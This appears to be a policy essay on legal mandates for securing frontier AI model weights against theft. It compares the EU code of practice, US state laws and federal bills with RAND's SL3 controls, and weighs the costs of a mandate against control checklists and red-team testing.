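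The EU's AI Act requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and for their physical infrastructure. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories must set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers their defences should stop, including outside attackers who don't work for a state, and insiders. An earlier draft named RAND's SL3 as the minimum, and the final code kept most of that requirement without naming SL3.

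The code also lists measures for reaching the goal, including a register of every copy of the weights, encryption of stored weights, background checks and outside security reviews. Another listed measure is confidential computing, which RAND's 2024 benchmarks first call for at SL4. A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

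| Law | Duty concerning weights | Attackers it identifies | Use of RAND's controls as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Describe security practices and follow them | Internal and external parties, of any strength | A company could adopt them as its published practices |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | Similar to California's |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Adopt safeguards | None by strength | Good evidence of serious effort, though no guarantee of compliance |
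| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Provide adequate protection and set a security goal | Non-state outsiders, insiders and other expected attackers | Strong evidence on theft, with gaps to fill on tampering |

None of these laws gives RAND's controls a special status, so the last column is a judgement about how useful they would be. SB 53 also requires companies to explain how they use national and international standards and industry best practices. A company that adopts RAND's framework can cite the NIST catalogue it draws on.

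The EU code exempts a model if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, so the legal duty can end as soon as a competitor publishes the weights of a more capable model.

### Proposals in Washington

Federal policy has changed quickly. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI because it feared overregulation. By September 2026, senators were discussing a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). RAND's controls would fit such a law well, since "reasonable steps" means little without a detailed list to compare a company's steps against.

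The administration has its own system, but outsiders can't easily judge it. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* describes an executive order that depends on developers volunteering their models for testing before release. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not published its AI framework, so it was unclear even which models were covered. An unpublished standard might improve security at the companies that see it, but it can't give customers, investors or other governments the common measure that RAND wanted its levels to provide.

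Three bills before Congress in early December would go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and set binding safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal standards and would rely on outside verifiers.

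A licence required only at release does nothing to protect a model's weights during months of internal use before release. The SAFE AI Act is better in this respect because evaluators would also test models before internal use. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim considers far too long.

The FRONTIER Act has the most developed system of outside checks. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes the July version of the bill, under which licensed verifiers would assess whether a very large developer's framework and precautions reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. At that rate, a company that ignored a serious weakness for a year would risk $365 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. The verifiers would need to decide what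 counts as acceptable protection for weights, and SL3 is an obvious candidate.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper, proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and several other agencies sort models into hazard levels within six months and attach safeguards to each level, much as governments do for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs. Federal examiners based inside the companies would check whether those safeguards protect the models from theft and misuse.

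A scale of hazard levels would settle which models need SL3, a question that RAND left to others. A law could require SL3 at one hazard level and SL4 at the next. Google DeepMind's policy already links dangerous abilities to RAND's levels, although the company itself decided which level each ability requires.

Two other proposals treat AI companies more like defence assets. Feldman and colleagues addressed their eight recommendations to the president and argued that the security of AI companies should not be "a private business decision". War on the Rocks (2025) made a similar case a year earlier, in reply to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had called for more disclosure by AI companies. The article argued that publishing a security plan does not stop spies.

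Amodei has since asked for much more than disclosure. His November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. The evaluators could also inspect weight security. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also supports a legal duty on developers to secure the systems they control, and would extend it to companies that host and run models. That extension matters for SL3 because a host may hold a complete copy of the weights.

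Support from companies is weak evidence that they would accept SL3. Nearly everyone can agree that developers should secure their systems, but people disagree once a law specifies how much security is required, who checks it and what happens to a company that fails.

### RAND's four options

RAND studied the choice of regulator before it wrote the SL3 controls. Mitch and colleagues compared security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and payment cards. They also interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. They described four ways to improve security at AI companies and rated the likely results of each.

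| Approach | Who would have to comply | Likely security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | Every developer of high-risk models | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the government | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Developers that choose to join | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | None |

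These ratings are expert judgements, and they follow almost directly from how many companies each approach covers and how hard it is for a company to leave. Mitch and colleagues did not pick a best approach. They argued that strict rules may be warranted if frontier AI could eventually cause a catastrophe, and that lighter ones may be enough if it can't.

Federal purchasing is the quickest of the four to use because it needs no new act of Congress. A purchasing rule could require any developer that sells a model to the government to meet SL3 everywhere it keeps that model's weights. However, a developer can avoid the rule by not selling to the government. If the controls slowed research at a company that earned most of its money from private customers, losing the government's business might cost the company less than complying.

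### Why companies may spend too little

A company whose model weights are stolen bears only part of the damage. Suppose a theft would cost the company $2 billion in lost business and cost everyone else $20 billion. Suppose also that safeguards costing $100 million a year would lower the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points. On average, they would save everyone else $400 million a year but the company only $40 million, so it would have no financial reason to buy them.

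These invented figures illustrate a real gap. If criminals used a stolen model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients would suffer most of the harm. They have no contract with the developer and would struggle to prove in court which copy of which model the criminals had used. Liability can therefore correct only part of the problem, and a catastrophe could cause more damage than any company could pay for.

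Competition gives developers a further reason to delay. A developer that spends three months changing how its researchers work with weights loses that time to a rival that doesn't, but if both make the change, neither falls behind. Both might prefer that outcome and still put the work off, because neither can be sure the other will do it. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees of AI companies who described a lax approach to safety and security, driven by fear of slowing down. A legal duty would protect careful companies from losing ground to less careful rivals, at least those under the same law.

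Faisal reported that Anne Neuberger criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for spending too little on security relative to the risks they themselves describe. The companies know more about those risks than anyone else does, so her criticism counts against the idea that they will spend enough once they understand the danger, though it doesn't prove that a mandate would be the best remedy.

Developers have strong reasons to prevent theft by a competitor, which would hurt them directly, but much weaker reasons to prevent theft by criminals who never sell a competing product. SL3 is mostly about such criminals, so the market gives companies less reason to reach SL3 than their interest in secrecy might suggest. This weakens the opposing argument, which Mitch and colleagues set out fairly, that developers already have strong reasons to guard their most valuable property, as well as plenty of money and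 talent.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and dozens of other organizations, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked Senate leaders in a September letter for binding government standards. They argued that the public can't tell whether companies follow even their own security commitments. This argument is strongest for model weights, because a theft may leave no visible trace.

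### The price of a mandate

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what SL3 would cost a frontier developer. Other security programs give a rough idea of the cost of proving compliance. The Pentagon estimated that an outside assessment of a contractor against the 110 requirements of NIST's SP 800-171 would cost a little over $100,000, not counting the cost of meeting them. GAO found in 2024 that getting a cloud service authorized under FedRAMP had cost providers from hundreds of thousands to several million dollars.

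A frontier developer could easily pay such sums. The larger cost of SL3 comes from changes to research, such as replacing software that gives people full access to the weights. For example, a developer that spends $10 billion a year might employ a security team costing $60 million. If the controls made its research just 2 percent less productive, it would lose about $200 million worth of work, more than three times the cost of the team, so an estimate that counted only staff and equipment would leave out most of the cost.

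The $60 million is 0.6 percent of that developer's spending. For a company that spends $200 million a year, the same team would cost 30 percent of its spending. Much of the work is the same for a small developer, which also needs someone on call at night, separate machines for keys and an outside team to attack its systems. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would benefit from rules their smaller rivals can't afford.

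A revenue threshold like California's exempts most small companies, but it is a poor measure of danger. Weights that help someone make a biological weapon are just as harmful if they come from a company with 50 employees. A better law would base the duty on a model's tested abilities and let small developers meet it by renting machines from a host that already has the controls. The host would supply the guarded building, the separate key system and the limits on outgoing data, but the developer would still have to manage its own staff.

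Critics also warn that American rules could help China by slowing American developers. SL3 isn't designed to stop states, which limits how much it can protect an American lead. Suppose a theft would shorten a developer's lead by six months, and SL3 lowers the yearly chance of a theft by a state from 20 to 15 percent. SL3 would then preserve an average of 5 percent of six months, or about nine days a year. If the controls slow research by 3 percent, the developer loses about 11 days a year. On these invented numbers, SL3 has little net effect on the lead over China. The case for requiring it depends much more on what criminals and insiders could do with the weights, and a government mainly worried about China should ask for SL4.

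A mandate could also push some developers towards publishing their weights, since published weights don't need protection from theft. A company that found SL3 too expensive might release its model openly and say it did so for the public's benefit. To prevent this, legislators would have to require an assessment of dangerous abilities before anyone publishes weights above a certain level.

Companies also dislike having to satisfy several governments at once. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues for a single federal law that overrides state laws, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the September Senate draft would do this. None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its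 allies want Congress to set minimum requirements that states can exceed.

The dispute over state-by-state rules matters less for weights than for most AI rules. A developer can show different warnings to customers in Texas and California, but it can't guard the same file at SL2 for one state and SL3 for another, so in practice it would meet the strictest standard everywhere. Repeated audits and reports would be wasteful, but states could avoid them by accepting one another's.

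### Do checklists improve security?

The best-known objection to mandatory controls is that companies learn to pass the inspection instead of stopping thieves. Since 2004, for example, Visa, Mastercard and other card companies have required businesses that handle card data to follow a common security standard, PCI DSS. An assessor certified Target as compliant in September 2013, about two months before thieves began stealing its customers' card data.

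Defenders of PCI DSS reply that a certificate shows compliance only at the time of the assessment. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, found that only 28 percent of the organizations it checked in 2019 had kept up full compliance between annual assessments, which is a good reason to check important controls continuously. Verizon also reported that none of the card breaches it had investigated over several years involved a fully compliant company. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an investigator who searches a company after a breach will nearly always find some requirement that it missed.

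Microsoft's cloud email service already had FedRAMP approval when hackers used the company's signing key to get into it in 2023. A government review board later called the intrusion preventable. In 2025, FedRAMP began moving from long written descriptions to automated evidence from the running systems. An SL3 law could start with automated evidence. For example, a regulator could ask for a daily count of the accounts that can copy weights, which is harder to fake than a policy document and quicker to read.

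Companies comply less when nobody checks. The Pentagon told its contractors to meet SP 800-171 by the end of 2017 and largely relied on their own reports of compliance. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors were not consistently using basic measures such as strong passwords and a second login step. The Pentagon has since been phasing in outside assessments. A law that let AI developers certify themselves at SL3 would probably lead to the same problem, which lawmakers can now foresee.

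There is also some evidence that simple checklists help. The British government reports that organizations with its Cyber Essentials certificate, which covers five basic technical controls, make 92 percent fewer insurance claims for cyber incidents. Careful organizations are more likely to get the certificate, so the controls don't account for the whole difference. The controls stop common, untargeted attacks, and nobody has comparable figures for a list as long as RAND's against attackers as determined as those in OC3.

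Outdated security rules can do harm as well as waste time. For years PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle card payments, required password changes every 90 days. In 2017 NIST advised against forced changes because people respond by choosing weaker and more predictable passwords. Companies still had to follow the old rule until a new version of the standard relaxed it for accounts with a second login step. The old version remained valid until March 2024.

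AI security requirements will become outdated quickly. The 2024 benchmark's seven-day deadline for critical updates is already too long against attackers who use AI. If that deadline had been written into a statute, Congress would have to change it, which would take much longer than a change by a regulator. The statute would only need to specify which attackers to defend against and the penalties, and NIST, which is working on its own AI overlays, could maintain the technical text.

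### A list of controls or a test?

A law could instead require a result, such as withstanding a specified attacker. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines a "design basis threat", an attacker that every nuclear power plant must be able to defeat. At least once every three years, a mock attack team tries to reach each plant's vital equipment. RAND's OC3 could serve as the design basis threat for model weights, since it already specifies the attackers' staff, time, budget and access. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act is a closer example. It requires major financial firms to let testers imitate real attackers against their live systems, usually every three years.

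A test like this measures what the public cares about, which is whether a thief can get the weights. It also lets the company choose its own defences, and a company can't pass by writing better documents. But one test is weak evidence, because defences that stop only half of all operations would pass it half the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system stops at least nine in ten, a company would need to pass 29 independent tests in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5 percent. An OC3 operation can cost $1 million and take several months, so the full series could cost $29 million and occupy the security team for years.

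Defenses against insiders are harder to test than defenses against hackers. A tester can pretend to be a dishonest researcher and try to copy a file, but can't ethically blackmail an employee. Testers also have to follow the law, so they can't try everything a criminal might. For bribery and extortion, a regulator will mostly have to rely on controls such as limits on access and approval by a second person.

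| | Fixed list of controls | Tested outcome |
|---|---|---|
| What a regulator can enforce | Whether each safeguard exists and works as described | Whether a particular team failed to take the weights |
| What it can't enforce | That the safeguards together stop a thief | Protection against methods the team didn't or couldn't try |
| Response to new attacks | Slow, until someone revises the list | Quick, if the testers keep up |
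| Effect on unusual designs | May require pointless work | Allows any design that succeeds |
| Proof after a theft | Clear if a safeguard was missing | Unclear, since good defences can also lose |

A standard that specifies only the outcome, and not the controls a company must have, makes it hard to tell bad luck from negligence when setting penalties. If thieves succeed against a company that had every required control, punishing it may be unfair and would encourage the next victim to keep quiet. If the company had ignored a required rule on copying weights, the regulator could easily justify a penalty.

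The American chemical industry's security rules show the risk of giving companies too much flexibility. Between 2007 and 2023, high-risk chemical plants had to meet broad performance standards for security, and the law barred the government from rejecting a plan because it lacked any particular measure. As a result, inspectors had to argue over each plant's plan separately. The program ended in July 2023 when Congress failed to renew it, so a regulator can also lose its powers for reasons unrelated to how well they work.

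Both methods need qualified people. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that audits under a proposed federal AI framework depended on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't yet exist. It described the plan as squeezing a "multi-year build into single sentences". The problem is most serious for new subjects such as loss of control. It is less serious for weight security, because FedRAMP already accredits assessors who check controls from the same NIST catalogue, though they would need training on matters such as AI clusters and compressed copies.

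Two existing rules show how a law could combine the list with the test. Since 2022, PCI DSS has let a company replace most of the standard's requirements with its own measures if it documents how they meet the same objectives and an assessor tests them. A 2018 Ohio law gives a company a defence in lawsuits over data breaches if its security program reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, including SP 800-53.

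A law based on SL3 would require the developer of a sufficiently dangerous model to withstand OC3 attackers. Meeting RAND's controls, or NIST's once they exist, would count as evidence of compliance, and a developer that replaced a control would have to show that its alternative worked. At least once a year, an outside team would attack the defences and try to move a decoy file the size of the weights past the limits on outgoing data. If the team succeeded, the developer would have a fixed time to repair the weakness before facing penalties or losing permission to train a more capable model.

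The developer would also have to report any confirmed theft of weights to the government within days, even if no one had been hurt. This is the cheapest part of the scheme, and legislators could pass it before they agree on the controls. The reports would give regulators their first real evidence of which attackers succeed in stealing weights.
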